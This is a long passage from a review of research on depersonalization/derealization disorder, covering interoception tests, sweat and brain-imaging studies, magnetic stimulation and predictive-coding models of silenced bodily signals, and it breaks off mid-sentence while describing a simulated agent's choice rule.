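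The brain scans are also hard to interpret. JM and the same five men each had three ten-minute scans, one while counting the scanner's noises, one while thinking about their day, and one while focusing on their breathing and heartbeat. Sedeño and colleagues measured how closely activity in 116 brain regions rose and fell together and treated the strongest correlations as links in a network. When JM focused on his body, his network was less tightly clustered than the controls', including around the insula and somatosensory cortex. In the other two scans, these measures did not differ significantly between JM and the controls.

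The simpler comparison of raw correlations only partly supports reading that as a problem specific to sensing the body. JM's connections were also weaker than the controls' when he counted noises, though the gap was smaller. One of the network differences also disappeared when the researchers compared networks with equal numbers of links. With one patient, five controls and many comparisons, some differences would probably turn up by chance.

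JM's results don't fit well with the idea that poor interoception causes emotional numbing. His score for numbing was not significantly higher than the controls'. He reported less concern than a group of healthy men did when he watched scenes of people hurting each other on purpose, but more concern over neutral scenes, such as someone handing over a book.

His results are compatible with those from Mainz. Counting scores varied a good deal among the patients there, and a group with a normal average can easily include someone who does badly.

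### The brain's response to each heartbeat

A heartbeat-evoked potential is a small brain response, recorded by EEG, that follows each heartbeat. Measuring it does not require people to notice their heartbeats, so guessing cannot improve their results.

To extract the brain's response to the heartbeat, researchers record electrical activity from the scalp and the heart at the same time. Software finds the R-peak, the tall spike in the heart's signal at each beat, and cuts out a short piece of EEG around it. *Validating genuine changes in heartbeat-evoked potentials using pseudotrials and surrogate procedures* (Steinfath, Herzog and colleagues, 2025) used pieces from 200 milliseconds before the R-peak to 600 milliseconds after. The software then averages the pieces. Brain activity unrelated to the heart differs from one piece to the next and mostly cancels out, which leaves the activity that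 regularly follows a beat. According to Salami and colleagues, the response normally appears between 200 and 500 milliseconds after the R-peak.

The heart's electrical field also reaches the scalp, and averaging cannot remove it because it recurs with every beat, as the brain's response does. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Heartbeat-evoked potentials reveal interoceptive dysfunction in clinical disorders* that researchers must filter it out first. A common method splits the EEG into components and discards those that closely match the recording from the heart.

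Schulz, Köster and colleagues (2015), in *Altered patterns of heartbeat-evoked potentials in depersonalization/derealization disorder*, recorded these responses in 23 patients and 24 healthy people, both at rest and during a heartbeat perception task. The size of the response did not differ between the groups overall, but healthy people had a larger response during the task than at rest, as other researchers have often found when people attend to their bodies. The patients showed no such increase (p = 0.031).

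This suggests that heartbeat signals reach the patients' brains, but that attending to the heart does not increase the brain's response as it normally would. The lack of an overall difference in response size is some evidence against another explanation, that the patients were already monitoring their hearts at rest and could not attend to them any more closely, because this should have made their resting response unusually large. The sample is too small for this evidence to be decisive.

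The two groups had similar heart rates, so a difference in heart rate probably doesn't explain the result. The patients had higher levels of alpha-amylase, an enzyme in saliva that increases with stress. Schulz and colleagues suggest that the altered brain response may be associated with greater activity in the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action. But levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, did not differ between the groups.

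Another reason for caution is that apparent differences in the brain's response to heartbeats can be misleading. Steinfath and colleagues studied 1,739 people, mostly around 70 years old, who pressed a button whenever they heard a certain tone. Their brain responses to heartbeats just before a tone seemed to be smaller when they then reacted faster, as one would expect if attention to the outside world reduced attention to the heart. Two checks showed that this difference was probably not real.

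In the first check, the researchers shuffled the recorded heartbeat times and repeated the analysis, which should shrink a true heartbeat effect but can leave a false one intact. They also placed fake heartbeat markers in the same stretches of EEG, averaged the activity around them, and subtracted the result from the apparent heartbeat response. The effects disappeared under these controls. They had apparently come from slow brain activity unrelated to the heart, perhaps produced by anticipating the next tone.

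The comparison between rest and a heartbeat task could have the same problem, because people who concentrate on a task differ from people at rest in many ways besides attention to the heart. Salami and colleagues note that the difference in the DPDR study appeared after 500 milliseconds, later than when they say the response normally appears. The difference would be much more convincing if it passed both checks in a new group of patients.

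### A reflex that attention should not affect

In *Cardiac modulation of startle is altered in depersonalization-/derealization disorder* (2016), Schulz, Matthey and colleagues looked for a problem in the brainstem. They played sudden loud noises to 22 patients and 23 healthy people at different moments in the cardiac cycle. After each beat, the brainstem receives pressure signals from the arteries, which can briefly weaken the startle reflex. The healthy group startled less at 100 and 300 milliseconds after the R-peak than at 0 and 400. The researchers found no effect of timing in the patients.

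Not paying attention to the heart wouldn't obviously change this reflex. Schulz and colleagues propose that the brainstem processes the signals abnormally, or that greater sympathetic activity interferes with them. The finding is the best evidence in this section that something goes wrong before signals reach the cortex. However, failing to find an effect in 22 patients is not strong evidence that the effect is absent. Much the same team ran the startle, heartbeat-response and Mainz counting studies, so independent replication would be valuable.

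An emulation whose simulated arteries carried no pulse should also startle equally at every point in the cardiac cycle, because its brainstem would receive no pressure signal. The builders therefore could not use the startle test to distinguish central suppression from missing input, but they could do so by checking which signals they were sending.

### What patients say about their bodies

Questionnaires show a clearer difference than heartbeat tasks do, though mainly in how people relate to their sensations. *Emotional Disembodiment and Depersonalization Experiences*, a Vanderbilt University dissertation, compares 22 people with DPDR, 14 with schizophrenia and 22 healthy people. The DPDR group reported poorer interoception than either of the other groups, particularly in trusting the body, listening to it, and using it to regulate distress.

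*Examining the association between depersonalisation traits and the bodily self* reports a similar pattern in people without a diagnosis. Those with more depersonalization trusted their bodily signals less, but depersonalization was not significantly linked to how much they noticed those signals. This fits the Mainz patients, who could apparently feel their toes.

Some questionnaire results conflict. In *Confrontation with others' emotions changes bodily resonance differently*, people with high and low depersonalization reported similar interoception on every scale except one, where those with high depersonalization seemed less able to distract themselves from pain or discomfort. *Dissociative experiences and self-reported interoceptive traits in maladaptive daydreamers*, which summarizes earlier research on dissociation more broadly, reports the opposite: dissociative people were more inclined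 to avoid unpleasant sensations. It also lists low trust in the body as one of the more consistent findings.

Some of that consistency may come from overlap between the questionnaires. A person who says parts of their body don't seem to belong to them will probably also say they don't feel at home in their body. The correlation between the two answers is therefore weak evidence of what caused either.

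The Vanderbilt dissertation also examines where people feel emotions, by having them mark changes in sensation on an outline of the body. In a general sample of 121 people, those with high depersonalization reported *stronger* bodily sensations during negative, high-arousal emotions and had more difficulty identifying and describing their feelings. The people with diagnosed DPDR also showed altered bodily maps, though they could still tell emotions apart. In interviews, some described unusually intense emotions in certain situations. This is hard to explain if the problem is simply that too little information arrives from the body.

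Maister and Ciaunica (2025), in *Self-portrait of a Stranger*, found something similar in people's mental images of their own faces. They used reverse correlation, in which people typically choose which of many randomly altered faces look most like them, and the choices are averaged into a picture. People with more depersonalization had less accurate images of themselves, but the images were more precise and contained more information. Other people rated these faces as younger and more emotionless. This suggests that depersonalization distorts a person's self-image rather than merely making it vaguer. The study concerns memory for faces, so it is only indirectly relevant to signals from the organs, although self-reported interoception was related to both depersonalization and accuracy.

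### What "dampened interoception" could mean

Researchers who say that interoception is dampened in DPDR could mean that the body's signals are weaker, that the brain detects them less well, that patients attend to them differently, or that patients detect them but don't feel them as their own.

The last of these has the most support. Patients report low trust in their bodies and profound detachment from them, but in the largest of these heartbeat-task studies their detection was close to normal. Altered attention is plausible and could explain the missing increase in the brain's response, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one small study. The evidence for poorer detection comes largely from JM. The startle result may reflect weaker signals within the brainstem, but no one has shown that the patients' organs send less information. Better tests could change this ranking, because the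 heartbeat tasks are poor enough to miss a real deficit in detection.

If the ranking is right, it weakens the case that too little bodily input causes the usual form of DPDR. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen to a brain that suddenly lost most of that input. It would also mean that an emulated person might count simulated heartbeats perfectly and still feel that the heart belonged to somebody else, so a heartbeat task would be a poor way for builders to check whether the simulated body felt real.

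## Emotional numbing and the insula: brain imaging, sweat responses and brain stimulation

Heartbeat tasks cannot measure emotional numbing. For that, researchers have to show or play people something moving and record how they react.

Patients usually say that their emotions have faded, not that they no longer know which emotion fits a situation. Medford, Sierra and colleagues (2016), in *Emotional Experience and Awareness of Self*, write that patients feel less reactive and that their emotional life seems to lack spontaneity. They find it very rare for someone to meet the criteria for the disorder without describing this. (JM, whose numbing score was unremarkable, may be an exception.)

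Most experiments use pictures from a standard collection that earlier viewers have rated. Participants may rate each picture's valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and arousal (how stirred up it makes them feel). The two ratings can vary independently, since a numb person might call a picture of an injury very unpleasant but feel calm.

Skin conductance does not depend on what people report. When the sympathetic nervous system becomes more active, sweat glands in the fingertips release a little sweat, and the skin conducts electricity better. Electrodes on two fingers measure the change in conductance, usually a fraction of a microsiemens. Because the brain triggers this response by sending signals to the body, a weak response doesn't show that the brain receives weak signals *from* the body.

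Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany the activity of nearby nerve cells. Researchers look for regions that are more active while people view unpleasant pictures than while they view neutral ones. If researchers report that unpleasant pictures did not "activate" the insula, they mean they found no reliable difference between the two conditions, and the insula might have been equally active in both.

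### The suppression account

Many of these experiments test a proposal by Sierra and Berrios (1998), in *DEPERSONALIZATION*, that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, shuts down emotional responses. In their model, the right dorsolateral (upper outer) prefrontal cortex becomes more active and keeps the person alert. It also inhibits the anterior cingulate, a region involved in emotion and pain, which leaves the person feeling mentally empty and indifferent to pain. A left prefrontal mechanism inhibits the amygdala, which detects threats and helps trigger the body's reaction to them. The body then reacts less, perceptions lose their emotional colouring, and the person describes the result as unreality or detachment.

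Later work added the insula to the account. *Testing a Neurobiological Model of Depersonalization Disorder Using Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* (Jay, Sierra and colleagues, 2014) started from the idea that the ventrolateral (lower outer) prefrontal cortex inhibits the insula.

Such a mechanism could help someone in mortal danger stay alert without being overwhelmed by fear. It would become a disorder if it started without danger or never stopped. The mechanism is a form of central suppression, but in the original version the brain mainly suppresses its own emotional reactions, and signals from the organs fade partly because the organs have less to react to.

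### Sweat responses to pictures and sounds

Sierra, Senior and colleagues (2002), in *Autonomic Response in Depersonalization Disorder*, describe a case from the 1960s in which two researchers were recording an anxious patient's skin conductance when an episode of depersonalization began. The trace, which had been fluctuating as it usually does in anxious people, went flat, and the patient's pulse slowed. One of the researchers later saw a similar pattern in a second patient, whose skin conductance became extremely active when her anxiety returned.

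To test the idea, Sierra and colleagues showed 15 pictures to 15 patients with chronic depersonalization, 15 healthy people and 11 people with panic disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder. None of the patients with depersonalization had taken medication for at least two months. The researchers also clapped without warning near each participant's ear and asked them to take a deep breath, because both normally produce a sweat response.

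| Average | Depersonalization | Healthy | Anxiety disorders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweat response to unpleasant pictures (microsiemens) | 0.017 | 0.074 | 0.103 |
| Sweat response to neutral pictures | 0.009 | 0.032 | 0.038 |
| Sweat response to the clap and deep breath | 0.261 | 0.240 | 0.350 |
| Unpleasant pictures that produced a response | 20% | 52% | 71% |
| Arousal rating of unpleasant pictures (1 to 9) | 3.2 | 5.8 | 7.4 |
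| Arousal rating of neutral pictures (1 to 9) | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

The patients with depersonalization differed significantly from both other groups on all three measures for unpleasant pictures, but not on the measures in the other rows. They rated the unpleasant pictures about as unpleasant as the other groups did, so they understood what they were looking at. They also rated these pictures less arousing than the neutral ones. Sierra and colleagues did not test that difference, but if it is real, it fits active suppression better than a general dullness.

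The normal response to the clap and deep breath suggests that the patients' nerves and sweat glands worked. The patients also responded faster than healthy people (after 1.6 seconds, against 2.3), as the model would predict if they were unusually alert. However, the researchers did not precisely control how loud the clap was or how deeply people breathed.

The suppression may not be specific to unpleasant things. The unpleasant pictures were also the most arousing, so the patients might respond less to anything arousing. When the researchers compared two pleasant and two unpleasant pictures with similar arousal ratings, the difference between groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), but four pictures are a weak test. Small sweat responses are also not specific to depersonalization. Sierra and colleagues cite similar findings in people who have trouble identifying their emotions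 and in people with antisocial personality disorder.

Medford and colleagues compared 14 patients with 25 healthy people and also found weaker sweat responses in the patients. The patients scored lower on all nine measures, and five of the differences were significant. However, the tests were one-tailed, which makes it easier to confirm a difference in the predicted direction. The differences were clearest when people looked at neutral pictures. This suggests that the patients' sweat glands were generally less active in the scanner, and it is hard to explain by suppression that starts only when something upsetting appears.

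In Mainz, Michal, Koechel and colleagues found nearly the opposite in *Depersonalization Disorder* (2013). They played emotional and neutral sounds to 22 patients with depersonalization and 15 patients who were equally depressed and anxious but did not have it. The patients with depersonalization rated the unpleasant sounds as more neutral, yet had larger sweat responses. They also had more spontaneous sweat responses during five minutes of rest (29.6 on average, against 13.1).

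Differences between the comparison groups probably explain part of the conflict. Anxious people tend to respond strongly, so almost anyone would look blunted beside them. Many of the comparison patients in Mainz were depressed, and depression can weaken emotional reactions, which might have made the patients with depersonalization look more reactive. Michal and colleagues had no matched healthy group, but in an exploratory comparison, the sweat responses of their patients with depersonalization resembled those of healthy people.

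The choice between pictures and sounds may matter too, since it is easier to look away from a picture than to shut out a sound. But results with pictures have also been inconsistent. Sierra, Senior and colleagues measured responses to happy and disgusted faces in 16 patients with depersonalization, 15 healthy people and 15 people with anxiety disorders in *Autonomic response in the perception of disgust and happiness in depersonalization disorder*. According to Michal and colleagues, the depersonalization patients did not differ significantly from the healthy group.

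Even the findings on resting skin conductance are inconsistent. In the 2002 study, it was lower in patients than in the anxious group, and the healthy group fell in between. Michal and colleagues cite two studies in which it was higher in patients than in healthy people.

These results point to different kinds of numbness. In the 2002 study, patients felt little and their bodies reacted little, so perhaps there was not much for them to feel. In the Mainz study, patients' bodies reacted to the sounds, but the reaction did not make the sounds seem as unpleasant as it presumably should have. This finding fits better with the heartbeat results, in which bodily signals seemed to reach patients without feeling like their own.

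The Mainz experiment also included a condition in which participants attended to the sensations of breathing while they listened. Patients with depersonalization reported milder symptoms afterwards, with an effect size of 0.65, usually considered medium. This is surprising because some of the surveyed meditators had felt unreal during breathing exercises. A few minutes of attention to the breath may have quite different effects from many hours of it. The patients also knew which condition they were in, and some may have expected it to help.

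A small study by Monde, Ketay and colleagues, *Preliminary physiological evidence for impaired emotion regulation in depersonalization disorder*, more directly supports the idea of strong emotional control. It found that patients were better than healthy people at suppressing emotions, but not at enhancing them. This difference appeared in their heart rates and did not depend on whether the emotion was pleasant.

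### The insula in the scanner

The claim that the insula is underactive in DPDR goes back to a very small 2001 study by Phillips, Medford and colleagues, *Depersonalisation disorder*, which shares its title with the London case series. The researchers scanned six patients, ten people with obsessive-compulsive disorder and six healthy people while they looked at unpleasant and neutral scenes. Both comparison groups found the unpleasant scenes much more emotive than the neutral ones, and their insulas responded more to the unpleasant scenes than the patients' insulas did. In the patients, the unpleasant scenes instead activated the right ventral (lower) prefrontal cortex.

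The patients' insulas did respond to the *neutral* scenes. An insula that received hardly any input should presumably have responded weakly to everything. A mechanism that suppressed the insula only when something unpleasant appeared could produce this pattern, but with only six patients, so could chance.

Medford and colleagues used a similar design with more people. Their 14 patients had been ill for 15 years on average, and all but two were unmedicated at the first scan. Patients and healthy participants saw alternating 30-second blocks of unpleasant and neutral pictures and pressed a button to say whether each scene was indoors or outdoors. The patients then took the anticonvulsant lamotrigine, and ten of them returned for another scan after about six months. The researchers classed five of these ten as improved because their depersonalization scores had fallen by at least 30%.

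| Comparison of responses to unpleasant pictures | Anterior insula | Prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| 14 patients and 25 healthy people at the first scan | No significant difference | Right dorsolateral part more active in patients |
| The five improved patients, before and after | No significant difference | Right dorsolateral part less active after treatment |
| Five improved and five unimproved patients at the second scan | Left side more active in the improved | No significant difference |

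Medford and colleagues conclude that a lack of activity in the anterior insula is related to numbness and that the insula "re-awakens" when patients get better. Their data give limited support to the second claim. The clearest evidence would be an increase in insula activity between the two scans in the five patients who improved. The researchers did not find one, though with only five people they could easily have missed it. They did find a difference between improved and unimproved patients at the second scan, but it has other possible explanations.

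The most obvious difference between the groups is depression. Averages calculated from the individual scores in the paper show that the unimproved patients scored 15.4 on a standard depression questionnaire at the second scan, and the improved patients scored 3.2. The gap was already large before treatment (13.2 and 3.2), so the two groups' brain responses may have differed from the start, for reasons unrelated to recovery from depersonalization. Depersonalization scores had also risen in four of the five unimproved patients, in two of them by more than 50%.

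There is also a mismatch between the sides of the brain. In Medford and colleagues' healthy participants, the cluster that responded more to unpleasant pictures was in the *right* anterior insula, but the researchers treat the *left* anterior insula as a region that responds in healthy people and recovers in improved patients. Both sides may well be involved in emotion, but the improved patients did not simply regain the healthy pattern.

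The study also can't show whether lamotrigine caused the improvement, because nobody took a placebo. Medford and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that placebo effects seem to be minimal in this disorder. One of the four patients who did not return said that the drug had abolished her symptoms and she no longer needed to be seen, so the researchers never rescanned the patient who may have recovered most.

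### How well the scans fit the suppression account

The best support for Sierra and Berrios's account is the greater activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. In Medford and colleagues' study, this area responded more to unpleasant pictures in patients than in healthy people. In patients who improved, it responded less after treatment than before. Sierra and Berrios would predict both findings. Both also come from direct comparisons, so they are stronger evidence than the findings about the insula.

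Medford and colleagues put more emphasis on the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which healthy people use to hold back emotions deliberately. Unpleasant pictures activated this area in patients at the first scan. At the second scan, the pictures activated it in patients who had not improved, but not in those who had. However, a direct comparison of the groups found no difference in this area. Activity can be significant in one group and not in another even when the groups are almost identical, if it barely passes the threshold in one and barely misses it in the other.

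Other findings fit the model poorly. It predicts that the anterior cingulate is inhibited, but in the same study this region responded more in patients than in healthy people. *Dissociation and Alterations in Brain Function and Structure* (Krause-Utz, Frost and colleagues, 2017) reports that it responded less in the 2001 study. In the model, the left prefrontal cortex inhibits the amygdala, but the extra activity in both studies was mainly on the right. The amygdala does not appear in any of Medford and colleagues' group results, even for healthy people, so their experiment could hardly have shown whether patients suppress it.

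Simeon and colleagues used positron emission tomography to measure how much glucose different parts of the brain consumed in eight patients and 24 healthy people. The patients' brains consumed less in part of the right temporal lobe and more in parietal and occipital areas, which help to process touch, sight and body position. Prefrontal and cingulate activity did not differ significantly between the groups. This is only weak evidence against the account, because participants were doing a verbal learning task, which may not have triggered a mechanism that suppresses emotion. The parietal and occipital differences do suggest that feelings of unreality may involve sensory regions as well as emotional control.

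Some evidence for suppression comes from a study, described by Krause-Utz and colleagues, of people with post-traumatic stress disorder who also had feelings of unreality. When the participants were shown fearful faces that they could not consciously see, their amygdala, insula and thalamus became more active. When they could see the faces, these regions did not respond significantly, and the ventral prefrontal cortex became more active. If people with DPDR react in the same way, their brains can produce an emotional response but stop it once they become aware of its cause. They may not react this way, because trauma seems to matter much less in DPDR than in post-traumatic stress disorder.

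### Magnetic stimulation

Scans can show that one region is active while another is less active, but not that the first is suppressing the second. A better test is to change activity in the first region and observe the effect. Transcranial magnetic stimulation does this with a coil held against the head, which sends magnetic pulses that produce small electric currents in the cortex below. Researchers generally expect about one pulse per second to reduce activity in the stimulated area for a while, and faster pulses to increase it. If the prefrontal cortex causes numbness by suppressing emotion, slow pulses over it should restore some feeling.

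In *Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation in the treatment of depersonalization*, Jay, Nestler and colleagues (2016) report that symptoms decreased after a single session over the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex in their earlier experiment. They then treated a series of patients repeatedly at the same site. Each session delivered 900 pulses over 15 minutes, at one pulse per second.

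However, symptoms can also improve after stimulation of a different brain region. Mantovani, Simeon and colleagues (2011), in *Temporo-parietal junction stimulation in the treatment of depersonalization disorder*, stimulated the right temporo-parietal junction of 12 patients for three weeks. This region, towards the back of the brain, helps combine sight, touch and balance into a sense of where the body is. Six patients responded. Five of them continued for another three weeks, and by the end their symptoms had improved by 68%.

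Perhaps there are two ways to relieve depersonalization, one through emotion and the other through the sense of the body's position. Or both treatments might work through a placebo effect. When patients who have been ill for years get attention from researchers and treatment with an impressive machine, some would probably report feeling better whatever the machine did. Researchers can check this with sham stimulation, which sounds and feels similar but has little or no effect on the brain. The 2011 trial was open, so patients knew they were getting the real treatment, and the 2016 case series had no comparison group. These results don't establish that the treatment works, let alone that it works by releasing the insula from prefrontal control.

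A convincing experiment would randomly assign patients to prefrontal, temporo-parietal or sham stimulation and measure their ratings, sweat responses and insula activity before and after. If the suppression account is right, all three measures should increase after slow prefrontal stimulation, and by more than in the other groups.

### What the 2024 review concluded

*Behavioural, autonomic, and neural responsivity in depersonalisation-derealisation disorder* (Millman, Huang and colleagues, 2024) systematically reviews experiments that tested explicit hypotheses in people with the disorder. Medford co-wrote the review, so it is not entirely independent of the research it covers, but its conclusions are cautious.

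They found some evidence that patients feel less in response to unpleasant images and sounds, and that brain circuits for regulating emotion are overactive when patients view unpleasant images. They consider both findings consistent with the neurobiological models. The evidence on sweat responses and other automatic bodily reactions was less consistent, particularly for emotional faces. Results conflicted on memory for emotional material and on how patients process information about themselves. Small samples, medication and other psychiatric disorders were common problems in the studies.

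This seems about right. The firmest result is that patients feel less, which is also what they say when they come to the clinic. We know much less about the cause.

### From low insula activity to weak bodily signals

Insula activity depends on the rest of the brain as well as on signals from the organs, so a less active insula is not necessarily receiving weaker signals. Several other explanations fit the data at least as well. These scans are therefore not good evidence that an emulation with a crude body would feel numb.

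One possible explanation is suppression, for the reasons above. Another is inattention. In Medford and colleagues' study, patients differed most from healthy people in the visual cortex, which was less active in patients during the unpleasant pictures. The researchers think emotion normally boosts visual processing and that this boost was weaker in patients. But patients might also have looked less closely at the unpleasant parts. Everyone was over 95% correct about whether scenes were indoors or outdoors, but people can usually tell that from the background.

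Depression could contribute too. The patients in this study scored higher on the depression questionnaire than the healthy participants (an average of 10.1 against 2.6), though most were below the usual clinical cut-off. Medication is a less likely explanation here, though it is harder to rule out in other studies, because few patients were taking any at the first scan and all ten took lamotrigine before the second.

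The numbness might instead come first and weaken the bodily signals. If a horrifying picture does not frighten someone, their heart does not speed up and their palms do not sweat, so the insula has no change to register. The 2002 sweat data fit this explanation, but the Mainz data do not.

The order would be easier to establish in an emulation, because its builders could record both the commands leaving the emulated brain and the signals coming back. If the emulated person saw something terrible and felt nothing, and the brain had never sent a command for a faster pulse, a better simulated heart might make no difference.

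Low activity in the insula may not be enough to cause numbness. Medford and colleagues point out that people with extensive damage to both insulas can still have emotional responses and recognise themselves. They suggest that the insula adds something subtler to experience, which people take for granted until they lose it.

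## Models of how bodily signals are silenced

Sierra and Berrios proposed that the prefrontal cortex suppresses emotion in depersonalization, but their model does not explain how a brain would come to discount its own body, or why it would go on doing so for years. Four later accounts try to explain this with predictive coding, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and learns from its errors. According to all four, the brain misjudges how reliable its information about the body is. They differ on which information it misjudges and whether it overestimates or underestimates that information's reliability.

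### Predictive coding

A brain has to work out what the heart is doing from noisy nerve signals. According to predictive coding, it predicts these signals from past experience and compares the prediction with the signals it receives. The difference is the prediction error.

In this theory, the process happens at different levels. A low level might deal with the timing of single heartbeats, and a high level with whether the person is in danger. Higher levels send predictions down, and lower levels send back only the errors in those predictions. The person's perception depends on the resulting predictions, so even a feeling such as fear is partly a guess about the state of the body.

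Suppose the brain predicts a calm heart but receives signals of a fast one. It can revise the prediction, or it can treat the signals as noise. It can also act to make the signals match the prediction, for example by slowing the heart or getting the person out of the room. The version of the theory that includes action is called active inference.

How much the brain revises its prediction depends on precision, the inverse of variance. *Past and Future Explanations for Depersonalization and Derealization Disorder* (Gatus, Jamieson and Stevenson, 2022) gives the example of crossing a dark room. Someone who has seen the room in the light has precise predictions about where things are and relies on them. In an unfamiliar place, predictions are vague, so the brain gives more weight to sensory input.

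If the prediction and the signal both follow a normal distribution, the best estimate is an average weighted by precision:

estimate = (m/v + o/σ²) ÷ (1/v + 1/σ²)

Here m is the predicted value and v its variance, and o is the observed signal and σ² its variance. In an invented example, the brain expects 70 heartbeats a minute, the signal indicates 120, and both variances are 25. The two sources get equal weight, so the estimate is 95. If the brain instead treats the signal as 20 times noisier, with a variance of 500, it gives the signal almost no weight, and the estimate falls to about 72 even though the heart is still beating 120 times a minute.

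### Presence as a match between prediction and body

*An interoceptive predictive coding model of conscious presence* (Seth, Suzuki and Critchley, 2012) offers an explanation of presence, the sense that oneself and the world are real. When the brain orders a change in the body, such as a faster pulse, it also predicts the signals that should come back. The paper suggests that the anterior insula compares this prediction with the signals that arrive, and that when the two match, the prediction cancels the error and the person feels present.

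For presence, Seth and colleagues require the brain's predictions to match *informative* signals, which change as brain, body and surroundings affect each other. A brain that received nothing from the body could predict "no signal" without ever being wrong, but on this account it would still lack presence.

Seth and colleagues attribute DPDR to imprecise predictions about the body. The idea comes from research on schizophrenia, in which imprecise predictions about the results of one's own movements might explain why some patients feel that somebody else controls them. Seth and colleagues contrast DPDR with chronic anxiety, in which strong prediction errors might overactivate the anterior insula. In DPDR, they suggest, imprecise predictions lead to an "excessive but undifferentiated suppression" of errors, which leaves the anterior insula underactive.

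It isn't clear why vague predictions would suppress bodily signals. In the heart rate illustration, a vaguer prediction with a variance of 125 raises the estimate from 95 to about 112, because the brain relies more on the signal. A person with vague predictions should therefore notice a racing heart more. Some further step is needed to explain how imprecision leads to numbness, and Seth and colleagues do not derive one mathematically.

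In these models, depersonalization could turn into a delusion if vague low-level predictions keep failing to account for bodily signals. The errors may spread upwards until the brain revises its beliefs about the self. Someone who had only felt dead might then come to believe that they *were* dead, a condition called the Cotard delusion. Most people with DPDR never reach that point, so on this account something at the higher levels must usually prevent the revision.

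The evidence for the anterior insula's role was indirect. In one experiment, false feedback about people's heartbeats increased activity in the right anterior insula, as expected if this region compares predicted and actual signals. But Seth and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet directly shown predictive coding of bodily signals there. They relied on the six-patient scanning study from 2001 as evidence of low insula activity in DPDR.

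The model also links presence to agency, the sense of controlling one's actions. Seth and colleagues put agency at a higher level, where it helps predict how the body will respond to what a person does. *Presence Is Reality*, a review of research on presence, describes a rival model in which presence gives rise to agency instead. Under either model, a body that did not respond to the brain's commands could disturb both presence and agency.

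### Other senses take over

To suggest what the missing step might be, Gatus and colleagues start from the rubber hand illusion, in which an experimenter strokes a visible rubber hand and the participant's hidden hand at the same time. Many participants begin to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. Vision and proprioception give conflicting locations for the hand. One explanation is that the brain resolves the conflict by giving less weight to signals from the real arm, so that vision determines where the hand seems to be.

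Gatus and colleagues propose that something similar happens to the inside of the body in DPDR. In their account, the brain's predictions about the heart and gut are imprecise, so sight, hearing and the other senses influence them too much. In the illustration, if the vague prediction is still 70 (variance 125) and the signal is still 120 (variance 25), but calm surroundings also suggest a heart rate of 70 with a variance of only 5, the estimate drops from 112 to about 78.

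So vague predictions could lead to a muted sense of the body if the brain had a more trusted source to fall back on. The account still lacks a reason for the brain to trust that source so much. From a quiet room, the brain can infer something about how fast the heart should beat, but very little about its actual rate.

### Failing to ignore oneself

Ciaunica, Seth and colleagues (2022) argue in *I overthink—Therefore I am not* that people with DPDR give signals from their own bodies too much weight. This is almost the opposite of the previous proposal, even though Seth co-wrote both papers.

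Their argument starts with sensory attenuation, in which the brain weakens sensations that it causes itself. This is why people usually can't tickle themselves. Attenuation also helps with movement. Just before a person reaches for a cherry, the brain predicts that the arm is moving, but signals from the arm correctly indicate that it is still. The brain has to ignore those signals briefly so that the movement can begin. Once the arm moves, its sensations are predictable and go largely unnoticed, so the person can attend to the cherry.

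Ciaunica and colleagues suggest that severe uncertainty disrupts the normal fading of familiar bodily sensations. After a car crash, a frightening drug experience or months of stress, the brain may treat every action as new and possibly dangerous, and so monitor the body constantly. The sensations of the person's own actions then stay vivid, and the brain takes them as evidence that somebody else is in control. The person feels split into one self that acts and another that watches.

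This account also explains why patients know that their lack of control is only a feeling. The brain can consider two explanations, "I am in control" and "I am not in control", and a higher-level belief in the first can persist while sensations support the second. A person with schizophrenia might instead conclude that someone else really is in control.

If we reduce the variance of the bodily signal in the illustration from 25 to 5 and leave the prediction unchanged, the estimate is 112. This matches the estimate from the vague prediction because only the ratio of the two variances matters. We therefore could not tell from an estimate of someone's perceived heart rate whether their predictions were too vague or their signals too strong.

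Ciaunica and colleagues write that the brain is biased towards prior beliefs about the self and cannot update them flexibly, but also that it may give too much precision to signals from inside the body. At any one level of processing, these effects would conflict, because the first would move the brain's estimate towards its prior beliefs and the second would move it towards the signals. Both could be true at different levels, but showing how would take a mathematical model, which the paper leaves to future work.

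This account does make some testable predictions. It predicts that people with DPDR should be unusually accurate at sensing their bodies, but the ordinary heartbeat scores in Mainz do not support this. It also predicts that patients should be oversensitive to their own face in a mirror or their own recorded voice, and should feel more like their former selves in dreams, when they are less preoccupied with themselves. *It Is Movement All the Way Down*, which takes up the same account, adds that people with depersonalization often seek contact with other people and their surroundings to get back into their bodies.

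### A simulated agent that tunes out its body

In *Depersonalization disorder as a systematic downregulation of interoceptive signals*, Saini, Ponzo and colleagues (2022) treat depersonalization as a way of coping with a body in a state of alarm when there seems to be no escape. They call the result "interoceptive silencing" and built a simulation based on this account.

The simulated agent has ten sensory channels, seven for the inside of its body and three for the outside world. Its overall state is either safety, with values around 20 in every channel, or danger, with values around 80. Active inference represents goals as expectations, so the agent's strong preference for safety is an expectation of being safe with a probability of 0.99.

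All ten channels start at 20. The researchers then raise the seven bodily signals to 80 and keep the three outer ones at 20. This resembles a panic attack in a quiet room, where the heart pounds but there is nothing visible to fear.

The agent can respond in three ways. Two are ordinary responses, and the agent assumes that neither will change what it senses, since there is nothing to fight and nothing to run from. The third is dissociation. This does not slow the heart either, but it makes the agent treat its bodily signals as noisier. The likelihood, which gives the probability of the observed signals, is

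p(o | s, c) = ∏ₘ ∏ₙ N(oₙ | sₙ, θₘₙσₙ²)^cₘ

In this equation, oₙ is the signal in channel n, sₙ is the true state behind it, and σₙ² is the signal's usual variance. N is the normal distribution. The number cₘ is 1 for the response the agent makes and 0 for the others, so only the chosen response affects the result. The multiplier θₘₙ is 1 for ordinary responses and greater than 1 for bodily channels during dissociation. Saini and colleagues set it to 100. (Their list of parameters applies this value to all ten channels, but their equation and explanation limit it to the seven bodily ones.)

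In the model, bodily signals have a variance of 25 and the agent's expectations have a variance of 100. With these values, an agent that stayed convinced of its safety would estimate a bodily signal of 80 at 68 without dissociation and at about 22 with it, so dissociation lets the agent go on believing that its body is calm.

### How the agent chooses

The agent scores each response m with this rule:

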